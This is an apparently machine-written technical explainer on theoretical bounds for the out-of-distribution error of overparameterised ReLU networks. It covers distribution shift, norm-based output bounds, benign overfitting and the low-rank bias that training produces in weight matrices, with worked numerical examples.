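# Theoretical bounds on out-of-distribution error for overparameterised neural networks, and the assumptions they make about the shifted inputs

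## Distribution shift, and what a bound on a network's output says about its error

A neural network learns from a sample of examples, and the standard guarantees on its accuracy cover new examples from the same source. In use the source often changes, for example when a hospital buys a different scanner or a car drives in snow for the first time. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a distribution other than the one that produced the training data. Some theorems bound a trained network's error on such inputs directly. Others, including those based on the structure of the weight matrices, bound only the size of the network's output, so drawing any conclusion about error takes a further step.

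### Two distributions and one rule

$P_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution of the training inputs, and $P_{\text{OOD}}$ is the distribution of the inputs that arrive later. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) assumes covariate shift, a widely studied setting in which the distribution of inputs changes but the rule $P(y\mid x)$ linking input to label does not. For example, a photograph of a truck still shows a truck when it is blurred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, also describes two cases that are harder to compare. Under label shift, the classes change in frequency, but each class looks the same as before. Under concept shift, $P(y\mid x)$ itself changes, so the old labels can be wrong for the new inputs.

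The expected loss of a predictor $f$ is its risk. Zhao writes the risk on a shifted distribution $Q$ as

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f),$$

which is bookkeeping, since it just defines the shift term $\Delta$. It is useful bookkeeping, though. Classical learning theory controls how far $R_P$ can lie from the average loss on the training sample, and none of it touches $\Delta$. One family of bounds controls $\Delta$ through a distance between the two distributions. The bounds on output size take a different route and never compare the two risks.

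### Why a perfect fit settles nothing elsewhere

An overparameterised network has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly. In *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) describe the training loss of such a network as having many global minima, perhaps infinitely many.

A model can fit its training data perfectly and still give any output on a shifted input. For example, let $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and let the training set consist of the input $(1,0)$ with label 1. Every $w = (1, c)$ fits perfectly, but the output on the input $(0,1)$ is $c$, which can be any number.

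The value of $c$ depends on how training proceeds. Proofs usually idealise training as gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps: $dw/dt = -\nabla L(w)$. Here the squared loss is $L = \tfrac12(w_1-1)^2$, and from $w_1=0$ the flow gives $w_1(t) = 1-e^{-t}$, or 0.632 at time 1. Ordinary gradient descent reaches 0.651 after ten steps of size 0.1 and 0.634 after a hundred steps of size 0.01, so the idealisation makes little difference here. The other weight has zero gradient, so training never changes it, and the output on $(0,1)$ is set by the random initialisation.

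Real networks behave no better. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained two networks of identical architecture to predict $\sin(x)$ for $x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. One received $x$ itself and the other received the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$. Both had an error of 0.3% on the training interval, measured as the mean absolute error divided by the mean absolute value of the target. Between $\pi$ and $3\pi$ the second network's error was still 0.3%, while the first network's was 155.9%, which is worse than the 100% it would get by answering zero everywhere. The second network had more or less received the answer as an input. The paper's point is that somebody has to supply the information that the function repeats, because the data on the interval do not establish it.

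They also prove a limit on how well testing can settle such questions. Suppose two candidate processes differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in root mean square on the training inputs, and the $n$ labels carry Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Consider any test, including cross-validation, that uses these data to decide which process produced them. When the true process is the one the test identifies less reliably, the test is correct with probability at most $\Phi(\sqrt n\,\varepsilon/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, $\sigma=0.1$ and 100 examples, this limit is 52%. With a million examples it is practically 100%, so the result is weak for any fixed pair that differs on the training inputs, given enough data. If the two processes agree exactly on the training region, the limit stays at 50% for every $n$, and they can still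 differ by any amount outside that region.

Zhao gives the simplest form of the argument. Let $A$ be a set of inputs that has probability zero in training and positive probability afterwards. Take two labelling rules that agree outside $A$ and give opposite labels on $A$. Both rules generate the same training data, so a learner that sees only those data produces the same predictor for both, and at each point of $A$ that predictor is wrong under one of the two rules. Assuming covariate shift does not help, because it guarantees that the labelling rule stays the same but not that the training data determine the rule on $A$.

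Every OOD bound therefore needs an assumption about the shift, and often another about the target. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) assumes full coverage, meaning that the training distribution gives positive probability to every point of a countable input space. If there are also finitely many candidate rules, a learner can succeed under any test distribution. Without full coverage the guarantee can fail, because there is a training distribution, still spread over infinitely many points, for which every learner fails on some target at any sample size. *Into the danger zone* (2026) instead assumes very smooth targets. They are holomorphic (complex-differentiable), so their values in one region determine their values further out. The estimators also have to be given, in advance, how far the test inputs can reach. Under these assumptions, the paper proves convergence rates well outside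 the training region.

Theorems that use a network's weights make another kind of assumption, about how the shifted inputs lie relative to those weights. Because this assumption does not involve the labels, these theorems can bound the network's output but cannot, on their own, guarantee that it is correct.

### The network, its norms and its margins

The network in these proofs is a stripped-down one:

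$$f(x) = W_L\,\sigma\big(W_{L-1}\cdots\sigma(W_2\,\sigma(W_1x))\cdots\big).$$

The $W_i$ are weight matrices, $L$ is the depth, and $\sigma$ is the ReLU function $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, which sets negative entries to zero. The output is a single number whose sign gives the class, $+1$ or $-1$, and whose absolute value $|f(x)|$ is the output magnitude. The network is bias-free, meaning no layer adds a constant, so $f(0)=0$ and doubling the input doubles the output. Most networks in practice have biases, and this difference matters below.

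Two norms measure how strongly a matrix acts. The spectral norm $\|W\|$ is the most by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 3 they are 4 and 5, so the norm ratio $r = \|W\|_F/\|W\|$ is 1.25. For the $100\times100$ identity matrix they are 1 and 10, and $r=10$, because no direction stands out. At the other extreme take

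$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared entries sum to 25, so the Frobenius norm is 5. The second row is half the first, so the matrix has rank one. It stretches the vector $(1,2)$ by a factor of 5 and sends the perpendicular vector $(2,-1)$ to zero, so the spectral norm is also 5 and $r=1$. The ratio $r$ is at least 1 for any nonzero matrix and equals 1 only at rank one, which is why Timor and colleagues use it as a continuous stand-in for rank (its square is known as the stable rank). The direction of $(1,2)$ is this matrix's dominant direction, or top singular direction. The residual component of an input is what remains after subtracting its part along that direction.

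The margin on a training example is the label times the output, $q = y f(x)$. If the label is $-1$, an output of $-2$ has margin $2$, while an output of $0.5$ has margin $-0.5$ and is a mistake. Most of these proofs use the exponential loss $e^{-q}$ or the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-q})$, both of which depend only on the margin.

Neither loss reaches a minimum on data that the network classifies correctly, since scaling up the weights always lowers it. Timor and colleagues note that when the loss tends to zero under gradient flow, the weights grow without limit and only their direction converges. A statement about output magnitude is therefore meaningless without a fixed scale, and the usual convention is to rescale the weights so that the smallest training margin is 1. An output of 0.1 in such a theorem is then at most a tenth of any training margin. Multiplying each matrix of a three-layer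 network by 10 leaves its classifications unchanged, but raises the smallest training margin to 1,000 and that output to 100. It is easy to forget this scaling when comparing a theorem with the raw outputs of a trained network.

### The trivial bound

Two facts bound the output with no analysis of the shift. ReLU never lengthens a vector, $\|\sigma(v)\|\le\|v\|$, because all it does is replace some entries by zero. And $\|Wv\|\le\|W\|\,\|v\|$, by the definition of the spectral norm. Applying them in turn from the last layer inwards gives

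$$|f(x)| \;\le\; \|W_L\|\,\|\sigma(W_{L-1}\cdots)\| \;\le\; \|W_L\|\,\|W_{L-1}\cdots\| \;\le\;\cdots\;\le\; \|x\|\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|.$$

Kang and colleagues use the same chain in their proofs. It is the natural baseline for more elaborate bounds. An OOD bound on the output that is no smaller than this product is vacuous, because the product already bounds the output at least as tightly.

The product depends on the shifted input only through its length. If the first layer is the rank-one matrix above and the second layer is $W_2=(2,1)/\sqrt5$, which has spectral norm 1, the trivial bound is 5 for every input of length one. The output is exactly 5 for the unit vector along $(1,2)$, so no smaller bound holds for all unit inputs, but it is 0 for the unit vector along $(2,-1)$. A better bound has to use the direction of the input, which assumptions about the shift can constrain.

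The product $\prod\|W_i\|$ also has a lower bound. Suppose some training input has length at most 1 and margin at least 1. Then $1\le |f(x_i)|\le\prod\|W_i\|$, so the trivial bound is at least 1 for any shifted input of length 1. The trivial bound can show that outputs are small for inputs close to the origin, but for inputs as long as the longest training examples, it is never smaller than the margin required in training.

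### From a small output to a loss near chance

Suppose, then, that someone has a better bound and the output really is small on shifted inputs (Kang and colleagues prove a theorem of this form for deep ReLU networks). The slope of the logistic loss lies between $-1$ and 0 everywhere. Moving the output from 0 to $f(x)$ therefore changes the loss by at most $|f(x)|$ from its value at zero output, which is $\log 2\approx0.693$. Averaging over the shifted inputs,

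$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] - \log 2\,\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,|f(x)|.$$

A forecaster who gives each class probability one half has a loss of exactly $\log 2$, so a small output means a loss near chance. The inequality uses no property of the labels, so it holds under covariate shift, under concept shift, and even for random labels. Because it bounds the loss from both above and below, a network with tiny outputs cannot do much worse or much better than chance on this loss.

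If $|f(x)|=0.1$ on every shifted input, the network gives its predicted class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.1})$, or 52.5%. The logistic loss is 0.644 if the sign is right every time and 0.744 if it is wrong every time. Both values must lie within 0.1 of 0.693, the loss at zero output. But the 0–1 error, the share of inputs that the network puts in the wrong class, is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second, because it depends only on the sign of the output, which a bound on $|f|$ does not determine. The exponential loss, which Kang and colleagues use in their setup, is 1 at zero output and differs from that by at most $e^{|f|}-1$, or 0.105 here.

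If a point in the set $A$ of Zhao's argument could have either label, the worse of the two possible logistic losses is $\log(1+e^{|f|})$, which is smallest at $f=0$, where it equals $\log 2$. Without an assumption that ties the labels on $A$ to the training data, no predictor can guarantee a loss below $\log 2$ there, and only low confidence protects against a large loss.

### The optimal constant solution

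Zero output is a sensible neutral answer when the two classes are equally common. In general the neutral answer is what Kang and colleagues call the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single output that minimises the training loss if the network must ignore its input:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal{L}(f, y_i).$$

For cross-entropy, the multi-class form of the logistic loss, the OCS predicts each label's frequency in the training set. For squared loss, it predicts the mean label.

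With nine positive examples to every negative one, the OCS gives the positive class a probability of 0.9. In a network with one output, this means $f=\log 9\approx2.2$, and the average loss at those class frequencies is 0.325, less than half the loss from zero output. Shrinking to zero is therefore different from reverting to the OCS. A bound on a bias-free network can show that the output shrinks to zero, but reverting to the OCS also requires either biases that add up to the OCS once the signal from the input has faded, or balanced classes, for which the OCS output is zero.

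Reverting to the OCS is useful with some losses and not others. Kang and colleagues consider a task with ten image classes, where the reward is $+1$ for naming the right class, $-4$ for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A network trained with squared loss to predict these rewards has an OCS of $-3.5$ for every class (a one-in-ten chance of $+1$ and a nine-in-ten chance of $-4$) and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains if it reverts to the OCS. An ordinary cross-entropy classifier trained on the same images reverts to the label frequencies. Abstaining is never the right answer in its training data, so it still names a class, which is probably wrong.

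## The basic proof: splitting weights into a dominant direction and a residual

The trivial bound uses a shifted input's length but not its direction. The simplest way to account for direction is to choose one unit vector $u$ and split both the weights and the input into parts parallel and perpendicular to $u$. If the weights lie mostly along $u$ and the shifted inputs lie mostly perpendicular to it, the output is small. The proof for a two-layer network takes a few lines, and Kang and colleagues use the same idea to prove their theorem for deep networks.

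### The derivation

Let the network have hidden weight vectors $w_k$ and output weights $v_k$, so that $f(x)=\sum_k v_k\,\sigma(w_k\cdot x)$. Write

$$w_k = a_k u + z_k,\qquad x = (u\cdot x)\,u + x_\perp,$$

with $z_k$ and $x_\perp$ perpendicular to $u$. Two of the four products in $w_k\cdot x$ vanish, which leaves $w_k\cdot x = a_k(u\cdot x) + z_k\cdot x_\perp$. ReLU satisfies $|\sigma(t)|\le|t|$, so

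$$|f(x)| \;\le\; \sum_k |v_k|\,\big(|a_k|\,|u\cdot x| + |z_k\cdot x_\perp|\big).$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $|z_k\cdot x_\perp|\le\|z_k\|\,\|x_\perp\|$. Averaging over the shifted inputs then gives

$$\mathbb{E}|f(x)| \;\le\; \sum_k |v_k|\,\big(|a_k|\,\mathbb{E}|u\cdot x| + \|z_k\|\,\mathbb{E}\|x_\perp\|\big).$$

The inequality holds for any choice of $u$ and any network of this form, including an untrained one. The proof makes no assumptions about training or labels.

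The bound is loose in two ways. First, it ignores cancellation between neurons. Two neurons with the same hidden weights and output weights $+1$ and $-1$ together contribute nothing to the output, but the bound counts both. Second, it allows the residual input $x_\perp$ to point along every $z_k$ at once, which is impossible if the $z_k$ point in different directions. An assumption about the shift can limit how well $x_\perp$ lines up with the residual weights, but no such assumption can make the bound account for cancellation.

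### Three assumptions about the residual input

For example, if a single hidden neuron has output weight 1, $a=1$ and $\|z\|=0.2$, and a shifted input $x$ has length 1 and $u\cdot x=0.1$, then the residual input has length $\sqrt{0.99}\approx0.995$. For comparison, the input $u$ produces an output of 1, and the trivial bound for this neuron is $\|w\|=\sqrt{1.04}\approx1.02$.

The weakest assumption bounds only the length of $x_\perp$, which limits the output to at most $0.1+0.2\times0.995\approx0.30$. An input whose residual points along $z$ reaches this value, so no tighter bound follows from the length alone.

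A stronger assumption limits how much of the residual input can fall in any one direction. Suppose $\mathbb{E}(e\cdot x_\perp)^2\le s^2$ for every unit vector $e$ perpendicular to $u$. A mean absolute value never exceeds the root mean square, so

$$\mathbb{E}|z\cdot x_\perp| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}(z\cdot x_\perp)^2} \;\le\; s\,\|z\|.$$

How much this tightens the bound depends entirely on $s$. If the squared length of 0.99 spreads evenly over 100 directions, $s$ is 0.0995 and the bound on the mean output falls to 0.12. If it all sits in one direction, $s$ is 0.995 and the bound returns to 0.30. A bound on the covariance gives the same result only if the residual inputs also average to zero. They might not if, for example, a new scanner adds the same faint pattern to every image. This shifts their mean without changing the covariance, and the pattern could lie along $z$.

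The strongest assumption is that $x_\perp$ points in a uniformly random direction, independent of the weights. Its expected squared component is then the same along each of the $d-1$ residual directions, so the root mean square of $z\cdot x_\perp$ is $\|z\|\,\|x_\perp\|/\sqrt{d-1}$. With $d=784$, the number of pixels in a 28-by-28 image, the root mean square is 0.007 and the bound on the mean output is about 0.107.

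For the mean, this is the previous assumption with the smallest possible $s$. A random direction also makes large residual terms rarer among individual inputs. With only a bound on the second moment, up to 4% of inputs could have a residual term more than five times the root mean square, compared with fewer than one in a million when the direction is random in 784 dimensions.

The factor of roughly $\sqrt d$ between the worst direction and a random one was already known from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the predicted class. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) showed that, for linear classifiers, the random noise needed to change the class is longer than the worst-case perturbation by a factor proportional to $\sqrt d$. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) looked for the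 worst perturbation within a random subspace of dimension $m$, and found that the factor becomes about $\sqrt{d/m}$. For 784 dimensions, the factor is 28 when the direction is fully random, but only 10 for the worst direction in a random subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions. Even a limited departure from a random direction can therefore remove much of the protection.

Fawzi and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary is nearly flat. They measure flatness by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side. Its radius must be at least $5d/m$ times the distance from the input to the boundary, or 3,920 times for a random direction in 784 dimensions. The theorem does not strictly cover ReLU networks, because their boundaries consist of flat pieces that generally meet at corners, where no ball fits. Fawzi and colleagues report that the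 estimates were still accurate for trained deep networks. The split bound has no curvature condition, but it limits the size of the output rather than the distance to a change of class.

### How close to rank one the weights must be

A single neuron is a slightly misleading example, because one could choose $u$ along its own weight vector and have no residual at all. The split matters when many neurons have to share one $u$. Let $W$ be the matrix with rows $w_k$, let $v$ be the vector of output weights, and take $u$ to be the top singular direction of $W$. Then $\sum_k a_k^2=\|W\|^2$, and the residual weights have total squared length

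$$\sum_k\|z_k\|^2 = \|W\|_F^2-\|W\|^2 = (r^2-1)\,\|W\|^2,$$

where $r$ is the norm ratio. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz across the neurons turns the split bound into

$$|f(x)| \;\le\; \|v\|\,\|W\|\,\Big(|u\cdot x| + \sqrt{r^2-1}\;\|x_\perp\|\Big).$$

The trivial bound is $\|v\|\,\|W\|\,\|x\|$. For an input of length 1 with $u\cdot x=0.1$, the split bound is smaller than the trivial bound only if $r<1.35$. For the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 3 ($r=1.25$), the split bound is 85% of the trivial bound. For the $100\times100$ identity matrix ($r=10$), it is ten times the trivial bound, so it is vacuous.

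Now suppose the residual input points in a random direction in 784 dimensions. The residual term shrinks by a factor of 28, and the condition relaxes to $r<25.3$. But $r$ is at most the square root of the rank, and so at most 28 here, which means almost any weight matrix satisfies the condition. The low-rank bias of training, which motivates the whole approach, is hardly needed under this assumption. It matters when the theorem assumes little about the shift, because the matrix must then be very close to rank one.

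Part of this demand comes from the Frobenius norm, which adds up the residual weights as though one input could excite all of them fully. Treating the neurons together avoids that. If $\tau$ is the second-largest singular value of $W$, then

$$|f(x)| \;\le\; \|v\|\,\|Wx\| \;\le\; \|v\|\sqrt{\|W\|^2(u\cdot x)^2+\tau^2\|x_\perp\|^2}.$$

This version never exceeds the trivial bound. For the matrix with entries 4 and 3, it is 75% of the trivial bound instead of 85%, and for the identity it equals the trivial bound.

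### From output to error in a model with a signal direction

The same split can yield a statement about error if the labels also depend on $u$. Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Leaky ReLU Networks with Moderate Input Dimension*, use it in this way. Benign overfitting means that a model fits its training data perfectly, wrong labels included, and still predicts well on new examples. In their data model an input with true label $y=\pm1$ is

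$$x = \sqrt{\gamma}\,y\,u + \sqrt{1-\gamma}\;\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N\big(0,\tfrac1d(I-uu^{\mathsf T})\big).$$

The noise $\xi$ is perpendicular to $u$ and has length close to 1, so the whole input does too. The signal strength $\gamma$ is roughly the share of the input's squared length that carries the label. (The paper's introduction prints the noise covariance with a different power of $1-\gamma$; the proofs use the version here.)

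A linear classifier with weights $w=au+z$ has margin $y\,w\cdot x=\sqrt\gamma\,a+\sqrt{1-\gamma}\;y\,\xi\cdot z$ on a new example. This is a Gaussian variable with mean $\sqrt\gamma\,a$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\gamma}\,\|z\|/\sqrt d$. The classifier is wrong when the margin is negative, so

$$\text{error} \;=\; \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{\gamma d}{1-\gamma}}\;\frac{a}{\|z\|}\right).$$

Let $d=1{,}000$ and $a/\|z\|=0.5$. The error is 5.6% at $\gamma=0.01$, and it rises to 31% if the signal in the inputs weakens to $\gamma=0.001$ while the classifier stays the same. Instead of the exact formula, Karhadkar and colleagues use an upper bound, $\exp\big(-\gamma d a^2/2(1-\gamma)\|z\|^2\big)$, which gives 28% and 88% in these two cases. The 88% is vacuous, since random guessing gives 50%. Their lower bound at the weaker signal is 30%, which is much closer to the exact error.

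The trivial bound does not change under this shift, because the inputs are as long as before. With $a=1$ and $\|z\|=2$, the root mean square of the output falls 40%, from 0.118 to 0.071, while the error rises more than fivefold. Even with no signal left, the root mean square stays near 0.063, all of it from the residual weights, and the output is equally likely to be positive or negative.

These error rates also depend on the noise staying random relative to $z$. Suppose $\gamma$ stays at 0.01 but the shift adds a small component to each input, along $z$ and against the true label. A component of length 0.05 cancels the average margin and raises the error to 50%, and one of length 0.1 raises it to 94%. The component barely changes the input's length and leaves the part along $u$ the same as in training.

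### How training sets the ratio

The ratio $a/\|z\|$ comes out of training, and Karhadkar and colleagues work out how large it must be. Their comparison point is the max-margin classifier, the shortest linear weight vector with margin at least 1 on every training example. Suppose $k$ of the $N$ training labels are wrong. One can build a vector that fits everything by using a part along $u$ for the correct labels and a residual part for the flipped ones, and its squared length is of order $1/\gamma+k/(1-\gamma)$. Consider a training method whose solution is at most a constant factor longer than the max-margin classifier. If its $a$ were too small, the residual weights would have to fit the correctly labelled examples by themselves, which takes a squared length of order $N$. When $k$ is a small enough fraction of $N$ and $\gamma$ is at least of order $1/k$, that is longer than the method allows.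 So $\sqrt\gamma\,a\ge\tfrac12$, and it follows that

$$\frac{a^2}{\|z\|^2} \;\ge\; c\,\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma k}$$

for some constant $c$. In the error bound $\gamma$ now cancels, leaving an error of at most $\exp(-c\,d/2k)$. Training on a weaker signal produces a larger $a$ to make up for it.

That compensation is for the signal strength in the training data. In the paper, test points come from the training distribution, but the error formula holds for any fixed $a$ and $z$, so one can use a different $\gamma$ at test time. This multiplies the exponent by the shifted value of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ divided by its training value. If $\gamma$ drops from 0.01 to 0.001, the multiplier is 0.099, and a guarantee of $e^{-10}$, or 0.005%, becomes 37%.

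The paper's main theorems concern a two-layer network with the leaky ReLU $\max(t,\alpha t)$, which multiplies negative inputs by $\alpha$. The output weights are fixed at $+1$ and $-1$, and gradient descent trains the hidden layer on the hinge loss $\max(0,1-q)$, which reaches zero once every margin $q$ is at least 1. The proof replaces $a/\|z\|$ with the smaller of $f(u)$ and $-f(-u)$, divided by the Frobenius norm of the residual weights.

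With high probability over the training data, the error is at most $\exp(-C\alpha^2d/k)$, provided that $d$ is at least of order $N$, $k$ is at most of order $\alpha^2N$, and $\gamma$ is at least of order $1/k$. A lower bound of $\exp(-C'd/\alpha k)$ has the same form. If $\gamma$ is below order $\alpha^3/d$, the network still reaches zero training loss, but its error is at least $1/8$. Earlier proofs for shallow networks needed $d$ of order $N^2\log N$ to make the training inputs nearly perpendicular. For 10,000 examples, that is about 900 million dimensions, constants aside, while this result needs about 10,000. The constants in all these theorems are unspecified, so none of them gives a numerical bound for a particular network.

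The proof of the harmful case applies the split bound to the training inputs. On these inputs, $|f(x_i)|$ is at least 1 and at most $\sqrt\gamma\sum_j|a_j|+\sqrt{1-\gamma}\sum_j|z_j\cdot\xi_i|$, so at least one of the two terms must be 1/2 or more. When the signal is very weak, this must be the residual term, which means the network has memorised noise.

*Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) relaxes the assumptions on the noise. It covers linear classifiers on general sub-Gaussian mixtures, where the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Like the network theorems, its results apply to new examples from the training distribution.

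### What training controls and what only the shift controls

Training fixes $v_k$, $a_k$ and $z_k$ before any shifted input arrives. Of these, the residual weights can be improved the most, usually with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives the exact rate of shrinkage in directions that never occur in the training inputs. The loss has no gradient in those directions, so each step multiplies the first-layer weights along them by $1-\eta\lambda/d$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. If $\eta\lambda/d$ is 0.0001, these weights halve in about 6,900 steps and fall to 1% of their original size in about 46,000.

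*How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (2024) proves that the weights on irrelevant input components decay exponentially, for linear networks and for ReLU networks trained on one example at a time. *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (2022) assumes Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on only a few directions. Weight decay brings the hidden weights into the span of those directions, and in the paper's experiment they did not reach it without weight decay. If that span has several dimensions, a single $u$ leaves a large residual however long training lasts.

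Wrong labels also keep the residual from vanishing. A linear classifier can fit a flipped example only through $z$, and Karhadkar and colleagues show that $\|z\|$ must be at least of order $a\sqrt{k\gamma/(1-\gamma)}$. $z$ then contains noise from the training set. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) shows that, for nearly perpendicular training inputs, the max-margin classifier is proportional to the true signal plus a sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. Fresh noise is random relative to this sum, but shifted inputs that reuse backgrounds from the training images are not, so the strongest of the three assumptions fails for them.

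Only the shift controls $\mathbb{E}|u\cdot x|$ and $\mathbb{E}\|x_\perp\|$. In the single-neuron example, 0.1 of the final 0.107 comes from $u\cdot x$, and no assumption about the residual reduces it. The bound is small mainly because the example assumes that the shifted input has only a small component along the dominant direction. One can check that assumption on a sample of unlabelled shifted inputs. But anyone who has the sample and the network can also measure $|f(x)|$ directly, so the bound is useful mainly when knowledge about the shift comes from another source.

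## Proofs about when training makes weight matrices nearly rank one

Unless the shift is close to random, the split bound is smaller than the trivial bound only if the norm ratio $r$ is close to 1. A layer-by-layer version of the bound needs a dominant direction in every weight matrix of a deep network. Low-rank bias, the tendency of training to produce such matrices, has a clean proof for deep linear networks with one output, where every layer tends to rank one. The proofs for ReLU networks are weaker, because some assume that training reaches a global optimum and others show that the rank stays above one.

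### Deep linear networks

Removing ReLU from the bias-free network leaves $f(x)=W_L\cdots W_1x$, which is linear in the input, although its layers still interact during training. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, study gradient flow on linearly separable data with losses such as the exponential and the logistic. They prove that the training loss tends to zero, every layer's Frobenius norm grows without limit, and $r\to1$ in every layer.

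The proof uses a quantity that training never changes. By the chain rule, the gradients of adjacent layers satisfy $W_{k+1}^{\mathsf T}\,\partial\mathcal L/\partial W_{k+1} = (\partial\mathcal L/\partial W_k)\,W_k^{\mathsf T}$, and it follows that

$$W_{k+1}^{\mathsf T}W_{k+1} - W_kW_k^{\mathsf T}$$

is constant in time. If this difference starts at zero, adjacent layers always have the same non-zero singular values. The last layer is a single row, because the network has one output, so it has rank one and every earlier layer must have rank one too. If the difference starts at some other value, it stays there while the weights grow, so it matters less and less. Ji and Telgarsky turn this into the bound $\|W_k\|_F^2-\|W_k\|^2\le D$, where $D$ depends only on the initial weights. Dividing by $\|W_k\|^2$ gives

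$$r^2 \;\le\; 1+\frac{D}{\|W_k\|^2}.$$

How soon the bound becomes useful depends on $D$. Suppose three layers have equal spectral norms, $D=10$, and the best linear classifier of length 1 has a smallest training margin of 0.1. The bound guarantees $r\le1.35$ once the spectral norms reach 3.5. If the layers are aligned with that classifier, the network's smallest margin is then 4.2, and the exponential loss on the example with that margin is 0.014. Guaranteeing $r\le1.05$ requires spectral norms of 9.9, where the margin is 96 and the loss is about $10^{-42}$, which is further than anyone trains a network. With $D=0.1$, the guarantee of 1.05 holds while the smallest margin is still below 0.1, so a small initialisation tightens this bound more than long training does.

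Adjacent layers also align, so the direction in which one layer's output is largest becomes the direction to which the next layer responds most strongly. If the loss is exponential or logistic and the training examples with the smallest margin span the input space, the first layer's dominant direction tends to the max-margin classifier $\bar u$. After enough training, the output on any input, shifted or not, is nearly proportional to $\bar u\cdot x$, which is the ideal case for the split bound. The theorem needs separable data, a single output and a starting loss no higher than that of a network that always outputs zero. Ji and Telgarsky prove much the same for gradient descent with suitably decreasing steps, and in a preliminary experiment they found a form of the alignment in AlexNet, a nonlinear image classifier.

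With ReLU, only the diagonal entries of the conservation law still hold in general, as Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) point out in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*. For each neuron, the squared length of the incoming weights minus that of the outgoing weights stays constant, but the law no longer restricts how the neurons' directions relate to each other. For example, let $W_2=(1,1)$ and let $W_1$ be the $2\times2$ identity. The diagonals of $W_2^{\mathsf T}W_2$ and $W_1W_1^{\mathsf T}$ agree, so the ReLU version of the law allows this pair even when $W_2^{\mathsf T}W_2-W_1W_1^{\mathsf T}$ starts at zero. The full law would require $W_1W_1^{\mathsf T}$ to be the all-ones matrix, which has rank one, whereas the identity has $r=\sqrt2$.

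### A ReLU network that converges to rank two

Timor and colleagues prove that the rank can stay above one, using a nearly minimal example. The training set has two unit inputs in the plane, at an angle $\theta$ between 90 and 180 degrees, and the targets are two linearly independent unit vectors. The network has two layers, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and it trains on the squared loss. The output layer must have rank two because the targets span two dimensions, so only the first layer's rank is in question.

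A rank-one first layer can fit these data exactly if its two neurons point in opposite directions, so that each is active on exactly one input and its output weight can produce that input's target. Gradient flow from small initial weights never reaches this solution. Once a neuron is active on only one input, its gradient lies along that input, so it can move only in that direction. Each neuron ends up pointing roughly at the input it is active on, and the angle between the two stays below 180 degrees, so the first layer has rank two if the loss reaches zero.

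This leaves open whether the first layer might end up very close to rank one. A further theorem addresses that, for output weights that start at zero and hidden weights that start small in uniformly random directions. With probability at least

$$2\left(\frac{\theta}{2\pi}\right)^2,$$

gradient flow reaches zero loss with both hidden weight vectors longer than $\sqrt3/2$ and the angle between them bounded away from 0 and 180 degrees. The expression is the probability that the two neurons start out active on one input each, and on different ones. It rises from 12.5% at 90 degrees towards 50% at 180.

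At 120 degrees the probability is 22%, and the theorem guarantees only that the final angle is between 60 and 150 degrees and the lengths are between 0.87 and 1.42. These ranges allow $r$ to be as low as 1.03, only slightly above the rank-one value of 1. The experiment by Timor and colleagues is more convincing. It used inputs about 90.6 degrees apart, started all weights at a scale of $10^{-4}$, and ran 3 million small steps of gradient descent. Of 288 runs, 79 reached a loss below $10^{-4}$, and none of those ended near low rank. This fits the mechanism in the proof, where two weight vectors each grow along their own input and end up nearly perpendicular, with similar lengths. That makes $r$ about 1.41, the largest value a $2\times2$ matrix can have.

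The result refutes the general claim that gradient flow minimises rank. It is less informative about how large $r$ becomes in a big network, because $r$ could never exceed 1.41 in the network studied.

### Deep networks with the smallest possible weights

Timor and colleagues also have a positive result, which concerns the shortest solution instead of the path of training. Suppose a shallow network of depth $k$ fits the training data, and each of its matrices has Frobenius norm at most $B$. Now consider all networks of a greater depth $k'$, at least as wide, that fit the same data, and take the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. If the targets are non-negative numbers, and some input of length at most 1 has a target of at least 1, then

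$$\frac1{k'}\sum_{i=1}^{k'}\frac1{r_i} \;\ge\; B^{-k/k'}.$$

Equivalently, the harmonic mean of the norm ratios is at most $B^{k/k'}$, which tends to 1 as the depth $k'$ grows. This bound does not involve the width of the deep network.

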